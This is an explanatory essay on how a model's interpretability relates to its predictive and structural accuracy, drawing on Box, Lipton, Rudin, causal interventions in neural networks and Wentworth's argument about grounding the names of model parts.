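# Understandable models and accurate models: how the ease of grasping a model relates to its truth about the world

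## What are the two things being compared?

A model is a description, equation, diagram or trained program that stands for some part of the world, called its target. People usually want a model to be both understandable and accurate. A weather map simple enough to read at a glance leaves out most of the atmosphere, while the programs behind good forecasts perform more calculations than anyone could follow. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over how the two qualities relate, often using different definitions of both. Interpretability, the general word for how well people can understand a model, has competing definitions. Some concern whether a person can trace cause and effect through the model's parts, and others concern how easily a person can grasp the model.

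Take a clinic that wants to know how likely a patient is to have flu. A statistician might write a regression equation:

risk score = b₀ + b₁ × temperature + b₂ × cough + b₃ × recent contact with a case

A fixed curve then turns the score into a probability. The numbers b₀ to b₃ are parameters, which means that the form of the equation doesn't specify their values. A computer estimates them by finding the values that bring the equation's outputs closest to the records of past patients. Because there are only four parameters, a doctor can see how much a cough adds to the score and work through a case by hand.

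A neural network is a program that can do the same job. It passes the patient's details, as numbers, through a series of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple rule to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero), and sends the result to the next layer. The weights, which are most of the network's parameters, start out random. Nobody chooses them individually; during training, a computer runs the network on past cases, measures how far the outputs are from the recorded outcomes, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, has about eight billion parameters.

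Both models fit the formula y = f(ξ, θ) + ε, which the statistician George Box (1979) used in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*. The measured output y is a function of inputs ξ and parameters θ, plus an error ε. The error is the combined effect of everything the modeller left out, usually because nobody knows about it, so two patients with identical inputs can still have different outcomes. Box treated the number of parameters as one important measure of simplicity, and by that measure the flu equation is far simpler than a large network.

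### Accurate in what sense?

Predictive accuracy is how often or how closely a model's outputs match outcomes that were not used to build it, such as those of next winter's patients. Structural accuracy is how far the model's parts and relations match the causes at work in the system being modeled. For example, a storm often follows when a barometer's needle drops, so the rule "falling needle, coming storm" predicts fairly well. But the needle does not cause the storm. Low air pressure moves the needle and also comes with bad weather, so pushing the needle down with a finger would not bring rain. Someone who took the rule as an account of causes would still forecast fairly well but would be wrong about the structure.

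The difference starts to matter when conditions change. If someone carries the barometer up a hill, the needle drops because the air is thinner, even though no storm is coming. The rule works only while the barometer stays at the same height, a condition the rule leaves out. It is just as common for a model to describe something well without allowing good predictions. Mechanics describes the flight of a tossed coin very well, but a person who cannot measure the flick of the thumb will call heads or tails no better than chance.

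### An explanation is a second model

Someone who cannot follow a neural network may ask for an explanation of what it does. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed treating any such explanation as a model in its own right, an "explanation model" that approximates the original and that people can read. Its method, SHAP, explains one prediction at a time. It starts from the network's average output and assigns each input, such as fever or cough, a positive or negative amount, so that the average and these amounts add up to the output for a particular patient. This sum describes the network directly and the patient's body only indirectly. The flu equation doesn't need a separate explanation model because it is simple enough to be its own best explanation.

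An explanation that is itself a model has its own accuracy. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the workings or behaviour of the model it explains. If the explanation produces outputs, researchers can measure how well it matches the model's behaviour by counting how often the two give the same output. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines "fidelity" as the share of examples on which the explanation gives the same answer as the black box, a model whose workings people cannot see or follow. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) likewise uses the black box as the reference for measuring the explanation.

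The count does not depend on what actually happened in the world. Suppose a black box correctly predicts whether 90 of 100 borrowers will repay, and a short decision rule agrees with it on 90 of the 100. The rule's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 100% if the ten disagreements fall on the ten borrowers the black box got wrong, and 80% if they all fall on other borrowers, because the rule then repeats the black box's ten errors and adds ten more.

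Two models can also agree on outputs without working the same way. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race and still reproduce the scores of a program that never does. Rudin claims only that COMPAS itself may well not depend on race beyond those correlations. Still, the possibility shows that faithfulness, like accuracy about the world, can mean getting the outputs right or getting the structure right, and that an imitation, like the barometer rule, can do the first without the second.

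Researchers disagree about how much this should worry a user. Rudin argues that if an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which 10% is wrong has no grounds for trusting any of it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, agree that explanations lose information, as every approximation does. They would therefore drop the all-or-nothing test and ask for which tasks, and which kinds of input, an explanation is faithful enough to use. That seems more workable, though it only helps users who can find out where the explanation fails.

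### Three relations

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky defined one object as a model of another, for some observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions of interest about the other. Minsky thought that definitions that leave out the observer are circular. When an explanation of the model is also involved, there are three relations to distinguish. The first is how well a given person can follow the model and reason with it. The second is faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches the model. The third is accuracy, which is how well the model predicts the world or represents its structure. Any of these relations can hold while another fails.

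A person can fully understand a model that is wrong about the world. In *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*, the organisation theorist William Starbuck (2004) recalls trying in 1966 to make sense of an experiment on teams playing a business game. He diagrammed the correlations between variables, and after a couple of weeks had a complete, logically integrated explanation of why each variable correlated with some and not with others. It then turned out that he had been explaining faulty data, because a research assistant had omitted two minus signs while correcting the data from one of the four treatments.

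Models that are accurate but hard to understand are now the more familiar case. A language model can add correctly even when none of its users could say how. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, examined how Llama 3.1 8B works out problems such as which month comes six months after August. Its paper, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, describes an addition module that operates on circular representations of numbers. The researchers suspect that people do not add this way.

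An explanation can be faithful to a model that is mistaken. For example, a flu network might learn to give a low risk whenever the temperature box on the form is blank. If a nurse forgets to take the temperature of a patient with flu, the network puts the risk near zero. An explanation that points to the blank box is faithful, even though the prediction is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not judge explanations against the correct answers, because people need explanations of wrong predictions as much as of right ones.

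They also invent a case in which explanations are unfaithful and nobody notices. A system highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's answer, but it actually picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. The model's answers are unchanged, and the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached them. Better results for the user therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

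### The worry before machine learning

The suspicion that clarity and truth exclude each other is much older than neural networks. The French poet Paul Valéry put it bluntly in a 1942 book. In the English wording on Goodreads' *The Collected Works of Paul Valéry, Vol. 14 Quotes*, he wrote that "A simple statement is bound to be untrue" and that one that is not simple is of no use. The first half is literally false, since "the drawer is empty" is simple and sometimes true. It is more plausible for large, complicated subjects, but even there Valéry claimed only that nobody can use complicated statements, not that they are true. His remark also doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, since a map that misplaces a road by a metre and a map that omits a river are both untrue.

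Bonini's paradox grew out of the doctoral dissertation of Charles Bonini, a fellow student of Starbuck's. Bonini wrote a computer simulation of a hypothetical firm deciding what to produce and what prices to charge. In 1963 he admitted that the simulation was too complex for anyone to trace the firm's behaviour through it: "we cannot pinpoint the explicit causal mechanism in the model". In 1971 John Dutton and Starbuck stated the problem generally, in two ways. In one, a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. In the other, which Starbuck repeats in the 2004 essay, a model that grows more realistic becomes "just as difficult to understand as the real-world processes it represents".

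The second wording is much stronger, because it implies that the modeller gains no understanding at all. That seems too strong even for Bonini's program. Bonini could change the firm's decision rules or its surroundings and run the years again, which nobody can do with a real company. One can learn from such trials without being able to read the code. Both wordings concern completeness and realism, so they bear on structural accuracy. Neither implies that a model must be complex to predict well, or that a model nobody can follow must be realistic.

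In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) wrote that a one-to-one model of interacting, evolving populations might need a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters. He expected that many of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure and that even good computers would be unable to solve the equations. Even a solution, he added, "would have no meaning for us". Faster computers have since made such equations easier to solve, but have not made the solutions easier to understand.

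Box's line, "all models are wrong but some are useful", is the most quoted of these sayings and the least like the others. SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces the first half to a 1976 paper and the full line to a section heading in the paper Box read at a conference in April 1978. Box's example in the later paper is the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often close, and its form reflects a physical view of how gas molecules behave. Box asked whether such a model is illuminating and useful. He saw no point in asking whether it is the whole truth, because the answer is always no.

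The saying applies to all models, including elaborate ones, and Box had warned in 1976 that a scientist cannot reach a correct model by piling on detail. So it does not set simplicity against truth as Valéry's does. It does not excuse every error either, since Box tells scientists in the same paper to look out for what is "importantly wrong". Some statisticians still dislike the saying. Amstat News (2015) reports that van der Laan dismissed it as "complete nonsense". Thad Tarpey argued in a 2009 talk that a model is only ever an approximation, and that a poor one should be called "useless" rather than "wrong" (abstract in *All Models are Right, Most are Useless*, Andrew Gelman's blog, 2012). Tarpey objects largely to the word "wrong", and like Box, he judges an approximation by what it is good for.

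Box gave several reasons for preferring models with few parameters, one of which applies only when a condition holds: "when important aspects of the truth are simple, simplicity illuminates". Valéry allowed for no such condition. There is a similar disagreement in current work on prediction. Lundberg and Lee describe a tension between accuracy and interpretability in large modern datasets, while Rudin calls it a myth that gaining one must mean losing some of the other. Does the conflict hold for every model, or does it depend on how complicated the target is and which kind of accuracy is wanted?

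## Does interpretability mean traceable cause and effect, or ease of grasp?

Whether understanding conflicts with accuracy also depends on what counts as understanding. Most of the competing definitions of interpretability describe one of two qualities. Traceability is how far one can follow cause and effect through a model's parts, and comprehensibility is how easily a given person can grasp the model. The flu equation has plenty of both, so a doctor who uses it has no reason to distinguish them, but larger models often have one without the other.

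Researchers have not agreed on which quality "interpretability" should name. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question. The related term "explainability" adds to the confusion. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers think a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, some think explainable models are always interpretable but not the reverse, and some use the two words interchangeably.

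### Following causes through the parts

Practitioners repeat a definition of interpretability as "the extent to which a cause and effect can be observed within a system". It probably comes from *Machine Learning Explainability vs Interpretability* (Gall, 2018), an article on the data science site KDnuggets. Gall, who worked for the technical publisher Packt, then reworded the definition in two ways, as how well you can predict what will happen after a change in the input or the parameters, and as the experience of inspecting an algorithm and thinking "yep, I can see what's happening here".

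These are different ideas, though Gall seems to have meant them as one. Someone can watch causes and effects without being able to predict the result of a change, or feel sure they see what is happening and be wrong. A later book chapter, Packt's *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability*, adds people to the definition, making interpretability the extent to which humans, including non-experts, can understand a model's cause and effect.

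Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a much stricter standard. They count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal workings, only if it meets four conditions. It must concern the network itself, not the larger product around it, such as a chatbot with a search tool. It must refer to things that really exist in the network, whereas other kinds of explanation may use convenient fictions. It must be falsifiable. And it must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it gives a continuous chain from cause to effect.

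They contrast such a chain with statistical relevance. On that weaker account, X explains Y whenever knowing X changes the probability of Y, that is, whenever P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y). Hot weather would then explain ice cream sales, but so would shark attacks, and the barometer's needle would explain the storm.

Matching the network's outputs isn't enough for Ayonrinde and Jaburi either, since an imitation can produce the same outputs by a different method, as with COMPAS. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations (the numbers its units produce) at each layer.

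None of the four conditions involves a person understanding the explanation. They treat comprehensibility separately, in a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise well. Without it, they argue, the whole project is intractable. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of whoever wants it.

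### Making sense to a person

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, drew on a dictionary to define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition does not refer to causes. Applying it requires testing whether people understand, and they suggested several ways to do so. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

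Other researchers have made prediction the definition. In a definition that O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Model Explainability and Interpretability* attributes to Kim and colleagues, a model is interpretable to the degree that one can consistently predict its output. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, turn this into mathematics. Let f be the model and g the user's mental model of it. Let τ be a translation into terms that mean something to the user, with one version for inputs and one for outputs. Leaving probabilities aside, the user can predict the model if, for every input x,

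τ_out(f(x)) = g(τ_in(x))

One can get an answer in the user's terms either by running the model on an input and translating its output, or by translating the input and letting the user predict the answer. The equation holds when both methods give the same answer.

Barbiero and colleagues call this condition "essential (but not enough)". It cannot feasibly be checked case by case, because even a ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, about 10³⁰. A user who predicts every output may still not understand how the model works inside. The translation also has to preserve meaning, so that "red" refers to the same things for the model as for the user. They therefore add that the model should keep only the information the task needs, share the user's concepts, and have a form the user can reason about, such as a linear model for someone who can reason only in linear terms.

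On this view, a model is interpretable only to particular people. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, says that interpretability depends on a given person's ability to understand a predictor from the predictor alone, and accepts that any judgment of interpretability is an opinion. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that time matters as well as expertise, since a doctor making a bedside decision needs an explanation they can understand quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one.

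*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, ties interpretation even less closely to mechanism. In this report, interpretation means working out what an output implies for one's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The driver can reach that interpretation without knowing the mechanism.

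This is nearly the opposite of Gall's usage, in which interpretability is about discerning the mechanics. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also differs from Broniatowski. For Chalmers, explainability in the narrow sense serves ordinary users, while interpretability serves scientists and may be quite technical. But Chalmers starts from a broad definition, explaining what AI systems do in terms a human can understand, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's. Mechanistic interpretability is the kind that does this through internal mechanisms. This seems sensible, since it treats tracing cause and effect as one way to reach understanding and allows for others.

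### Where the two meet

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the definition that best combines the two meanings, taken from a survey by Biran and Cotton: "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". It requires both a cause and someone who understands it. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) makes both requirements explicit, calling a model more interpretable if a person can more easily "understand and trace back" why it made a decision. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) attributes the same combination to a definition by Christoph Molnar, but Molnar refers only to making a system's behaviour and predictions understandable to humans.

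The two can conflict in practice, even when one sentence combines them. Miller's own review of the social sciences found that people rarely expect a complete cause. They pick one or two causes from a great many, and usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang. An ordinary listener is therefore unlikely to want the gapless chain that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for.

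Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, respond by giving the two jobs different names. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. One could write down every weight, the connections between the units and the numbers for one image, and deduce the category the network chose. They argue that this deduction is an explanation by a standard philosophical account, and that a bigger network would only make it longer. A network can therefore be explained even when it is too complex to understand. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand, for example by restricting it to one patient.

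Many philosophers would object that an explanation nobody understands explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues admit that their view allows many unsatisfying explanations, but reply that people can explain things they don't understand, as students often do. The dispute is partly about what the word "explanation" means, and their main point, that having the full trace is different from understanding it, holds either way.

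### Lipton's four meanings

Lipton's taxonomy shows that people may mean many different qualities when they call a model interpretable. Three of these are kinds of transparency, which concerns how the model works.

Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person be able to take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The flu equation takes three multiplications and a few additions. Llama 3.1 8B needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each fragment of a word it produces, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 250 years per fragment. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human brains are so limited that its meaning can vary only within several orders of magnitude.

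Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. A node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic is. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. Mathematicians can prove that fitting a linear model leads to a unique solution, but Lipton noted that deep learning offered no comparable guarantee.

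The remaining meaning is post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that someone produces after training and that need not describe how the model computed it. It can be a sentence, a picture, a list of similar past cases, or a simple model that imitates the original near one input. Explaining a model this way doesn't reduce its predictive accuracy, because the model itself doesn't change. People's accounts of their own choices are also post-hoc explanations. Human brains have none of the three kinds of transparency, and people may decide by one process and explain by another.

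Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs isn't simulatable, and one with elaborate hand-made inputs isn't decomposable. Linear models often need such elaborate inputs to perform as well as neural networks, which can work from nearly raw data. Deep decision trees and unwieldy lists of rules can also be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton concluded that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense.

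Physicists have recently put more weight on the type of model. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat interpretability as mainly a matter of a model's form, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs and parameters. They compare it to the length of the shortest description of the model. They rank formulas with few parameters near the top and deep networks near the bottom, but warn that the ranking is subjective. They rank even open networks low because someone can read the code, as with a random number generator, and still be unable to predict the output. This is compatible with Lipton's argument, since a formula with thousands of terms also has a long description.

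### Watching a part and changing it

Gall's definition uses the word "observed", but being able to observe a network does not make it interpretable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can read every number inside a network exactly, repeat any run, and alter any part. If observation were enough, every network with public weights would already be interpretable.

Suppose a small flu network contains two units, A and B. A responds to fever, and B copies A's value, a, so b = a. The output is 3a + 0 × b. Someone who watches the network run on a thousand patients will see B become active just before every high output, and may well conclude that B produces it. A researcher can check this by holding B at zero and running the network on the same patients again. The outputs don't change, whereas holding A at zero changes the output for every patient with a fever. B and the output rise together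 because A drives both, just as low air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this reasoning to language models, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. On the lowest rung, a researcher studying a model that refuses some harmful requests might find that P(refusal | h) ≠ P(refusal), where h is the activations at one layer. These activations help predict whether the model will refuse, but they don't necessarily cause the refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both.

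On the second rung, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value h̃ and leaves the rest of the computation alone. Pearl writes this as P(refusal | do(h = h̃)), where "do" means that the value was imposed, not just observed. If the refusal rate changes, the layer influences refusal under the conditions of the test, but it may not be the only mechanism, and the result may not hold for new tricks that users invent to get round refusals. On the top rung, the researcher takes a single prompt that the model complied with and asks what change to the activations would have made it refuse. Miller places people's questions on the same ladder. Answering "what happened?" requires only association, "how?" requires an imagined intervention, and "why?" requires the counterfactual reasoning of the top rung.

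The gap between the rungs causes trouble in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a simple classifier reads a concept from a model's activations very accurately, but pushing the activations in the corresponding direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. They compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, which requires a magnet because the two look and weigh the same.

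Interventions can also mislead. If two units do the same job, silencing only one may change nothing, even though the network uses both. Still, interventions can rule out explanations that observation alone cannot. So traceability should mean knowing what would happen if one changed a part, which was Gall's first rewording, and not just having a record of what happened in order.

### Three test cases

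A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. In a tree with 10,000 nodes, about half are questions and half are final answers. If the tree is well balanced, a given patient meets only twelve or thirteen questions. A doctor can follow them, and can change one answer and see where the new branch leads, so the tree is highly traceable. But no doctor could hold 5,000 questions in mind, or tell from the chart what tends to raise the risk. Lipton noted that the simulatability of a tree can refer to its total size or to the length of the path for a single case, and that the size can grow much faster than the path. If interpretability is defined as being able to predict a model's outputs, the tree's interpretability depends on whether the doctor has the chart, because the doctor can predict every output with it but very few without it. For Erasmus and colleagues, the tree's answers would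 have complete explanations that are hard to understand.

In the second case, the stated reason is easy to understand but made up. Suppose a lender's program rejects an applicant because of her postcode, and a separate program, trained on what loan officers usually write, gives low income as the reason. Lipton describes a real system of this kind, in which one model chose moves in a game and another produced explanations modelled on those of human players. The explanations might not have described the actual decisions, "however plausible they appear".

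The applicant understands the sentence, so the sentence seems to fit the wording of Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. It might also pass their forward simulation test. If people with low incomes mostly live in the postcodes that the program rejects, anyone who believes the sentence will predict most of the program's decisions. Counterfactual simulation would expose it better, because an applicant who doubled her income and kept her address would get the same answer. Miller's definition excludes the case because the applicant has not understood the cause of the decision. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, would call the sentence a justification, meaning a reason to think a decision is good that doesn't necessarily describe how anyone reached it. Institutions run by people also give such justifications. Lipton mentions university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has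 often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

For the last case, add one term to the flu equation:

risk score = b₀ + b₁ × temperature + b₂ × cough + b₃ × recent contact with a case + b₄ × vaccinated

Suppose b₄ should be −0.8 and someone typed 0.8. The formula now rates vaccinated patients as more likely to have flu, but it is as easy to follow as before. A doctor can still calculate every output, predict the effect of any change, and name the cause of each score. Forward simulation wouldn't catch the mistake, because Doshi-Velez and Kim score people against the model's output "regardless of the true output". Gambhir and colleagues likewise say that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1.0 in the same units.

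A doctor who knows about vaccines may notice the plus sign, so the formula's clarity is useful here. But that knowledge has to come from outside the formula, and the sign alone proves little. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Leblanc, who writes that interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee", makes a similar point with Anscombe's quartet. These four small datasets look completely different on a graph but give almost the same straight line, so someone who has only the line cannot tell which data it came from.

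### Neither definition mentions the world

A model is traceable if a person can follow the causes inside it, and comprehensible if a person can grasp it as a whole. Neither property shows whether the model is true. A causal claim about the model can be correct while the matching claim about the world is wrong. In the flu equation, changing the cough entry from yes to no lowers the score, but giving the patient cough syrup, which may change that entry, won't cure the flu.

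Several authors discuss truth using a term other than "interpretability". Doshi-Velez and Kim list causality as a separate goal, which a model meets if the change it predicts would also occur in the real system. They think interpretability can help people check whether a model meets this goal. Gambhir and colleagues use "explainability" for the ability to connect a model with existing scientific knowledge. Some formulas for the density of dark matter around galaxies are interpretable in their sense but not fully explainable, because physicists know what each parameter does but not why the curve has its shape. Agreement with existing knowledge does not guarantee that a model is true, since that knowledge may be wrong.

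Rudin's definition comes closer to requiring that a model fit the world. In the wording that Broniatowski quotes, an interpretable model has a form that makes it "useful to someone" or that obeys structural knowledge of the domain, such as causality or physical constraints. A useful model can therefore qualify without obeying any such knowledge. Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation to map accurately onto the world, but when they explain a network's output, it only has to map accurately onto the network. By their standard, one could perfectly explain why the mistyped formula gave a vaccinated patient a high score.

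For Chalmers, part of interpretability is finding out what a system's internal representations stand for, such as Paris or cats, which links interpretability to the world in another way. This doesn't guarantee truth either, because a representation can be about Paris and still be wrong about it. But it does require the parts of a model to refer to something, which tracing and ease of grasp do not. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further and treats interpretability as that link to the world.

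## Do the names on a model's parts tell us what they represent?

Wentworth (2022) starts an argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* with a small causal diagram of the kind Judea Pearl uses. Its five nodes stand for variables, and its arrows run from causes to effects. The season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely someone is to run the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. Most people find this diagram easy to read. Wentworth claims that much of the ease comes from the English words on the nodes, which play no part in the mathematics.

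The diagram corresponds to a formula:

P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

Each factor is a table of probabilities, and a computer answers questions by multiplying and adding entries from the tables. Suppose that on any summer day rain and the sprinkler each have a 30% chance, independently of each other, and the pavement is wet exactly when it has rained, the sprinkler has run, or both. The pavement is then wet on 51% of days. Someone who sees that it is wet should put the chance of rain at 0.30/0.51, or about 59%. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance drops back to 30%, because the sprinkler would have wet the pavement with or without rain.

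If we replace "rain" with "xq7", "sprinkler" with "b2k", and the other names with similar strings, the formula still gives 59% and 30%, but a newcomer can't tell what the percentages refer to. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe something else. For example, the season might affect the temperature of a bedroom and how much its owner exercises, both of which affect sleep, which affects the next day's productivity.

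Wentworth considers the objection that this is unfair because a causal model isn't meant to connect its symbols to real objects. He agrees that it isn't, but replies that making this connection is "exactly what interpretability is all about". Grounding is the match between a part of a model and the thing people take it to represent. A typical success in interpreting a neural network would be finding a neuron (or unit) that reliably activates in response to trees and nothing else. The equivalent task for the diagram is to remove the names and work out what each node represents. Wentworth thinks nobody is better at this for diagrams than for networks. A node named "tree" needs the same checks as a neuron, such as tests on photographs of bare trees and green walls.

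Lipton's doubts about linear models concerned those that are huge or have obscure inputs, but Wentworth's complaint applies even to a diagram with five nodes. Wentworth adds that the success of deep learning may be lucky in one respect, because people can easily see that they don't know what a network's unnamed units mean. A node called "sprinkler", by contrast, can make people think they know what it means.

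### Wishful names

An earlier form of this argument appears in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a 1976 paper by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. According to a later review by Ireson-Paine, McDermott ridiculed three common mistakes in AI research and admitted to making them himself. One was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer would like part of a program to do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

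McDermott applied the same test to programs that stored facts as links between symbols. Such a program might represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), where IS-A is the link. Renaming one symbol gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* renames all three, giving G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell whether that was about happiness or apples, and Yudkowsky points out that the English names, once deleted, can't be recovered from what is left.

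Yudkowsky also argues that the program's HAPPINESS symbol connects only to other symbols, so removing its name leaves no way to recover its meaning. By contrast, someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log can recognise the animal again under any name, because their idea of it connects to what they see. Knowing only a list of facts about "beavers" might not be enough to recognise one.

A part that does have such connections passes the test. If a rain gauge supplies the value of the rain node, the node still tracks rain when it is renamed "xq7", and anyone who compares its values with the weather can work out what it stands for. Renaming therefore removes one bad reason for thinking that a part has a meaning, but it doesn't show that the part is meaningless. McDermott used the phrase "until proven innocent" to describe the researcher's position.

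Mitchell extends the criticism to the names of tests. When programs outscored people on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its name, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although a program could score well on such tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts. People can also attach wishful names after training, when they interpret a network's neurons. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) warns that a description of a neuron can mislead if nobody checks that the concept activates it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adds that a part people can describe in human terms may still not work the way the human concept does.

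### What remains without the names

Many readers disagreed with Wentworth's post, and several gave strong replies. One was that Wentworth had conflated two facets of interpretability, following how a model's components combine to produce its output and knowing what those components stand for. The computation is much easier to follow in a decision tree or a small causal diagram than in a neural network, even if their components are similarly grounded.

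In the renamed diagram, for example, a reader who doesn't know what "xq7" means can still see that it and "b2k" are separate causes of the same effect, and that learning about one changes the probability of the other. The diagram has lost its grounding but kept its traceability. Traceability is useful by itself. Another commenter described an engineer who recognises that part of a program computes a Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies. The engineer can replace that part with a tested library routine without knowing whether the signal is speech or an earthquake. So Wentworth's statement that interpretability is all about grounding is best read as a proposal about how to use the word, and it would exclude a kind of understanding that engineers rely on.

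A related reply was that a known structure limits what a system can compute. Causal diagrams with probabilities are a type of Bayes net, and a program that uses a Bayes net answers questions with a standard inference algorithm that people understand. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running this algorithm on a large Bayes net hidden in its weights, they would count that as enormous progress. Even if they couldn't read the hidden net, they would know what kind of calculation was going on and could rule out many others. Anyone who builds the system as a Bayes net knows this from the start. Wentworth partly accepted the point, but replied that a Bayes net without the inference algorithm is a circuit of connected parts much like a neural network.

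Other critics argued that there is often good reason to trust the names. In a system that people build by hand, "season" may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a watering schedule or a sensor on the valve. A deep network might learn to ignore the valve sensor when other inputs contradict it. This could protect it against a broken sensor, but would also make it harder to tell what the network's internal "sprinkler" value meant. Someone also objected that a model's variables have names because the data came with names, so removing them does change the content, turning a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one.

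That last objection seems right about the modeller's knowledge but wrong about the calculation, which is the same either way. It also applies mainly to inputs and outputs, since the clinic's records have a column called "cough" but none for the units in the middle of a flu network. Even an input's heading can mislead, because the "cough" column contains what somebody ticked on a form.

Wentworth answered that we should compare models built the same way. Nobody can write by hand a logical or probabilistic model that does everything a large neural network does, so a computer would have to learn most of its structure from data. The learned nodes would have no names, and nobody would have time to name a billion of them. Conversely, a person who designed a tiny neural network by hand and chose a meaning for each unit could read it. The advantage therefore comes from building by hand and has little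 to do with logic or probability. Wentworth added that large programs written by people have the same problem, because their variables stop matching what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this.

He conceded that, for systems of equal size, the problem is much worse when a computer generates the system. A critic replied that this contradicted his claim that deep learning is no less interpretable than the alternatives. Another critic thought that a programmer's mistake is easier to fix than a mismatch produced by an opaque learning process.

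### Five parameters and five thousand

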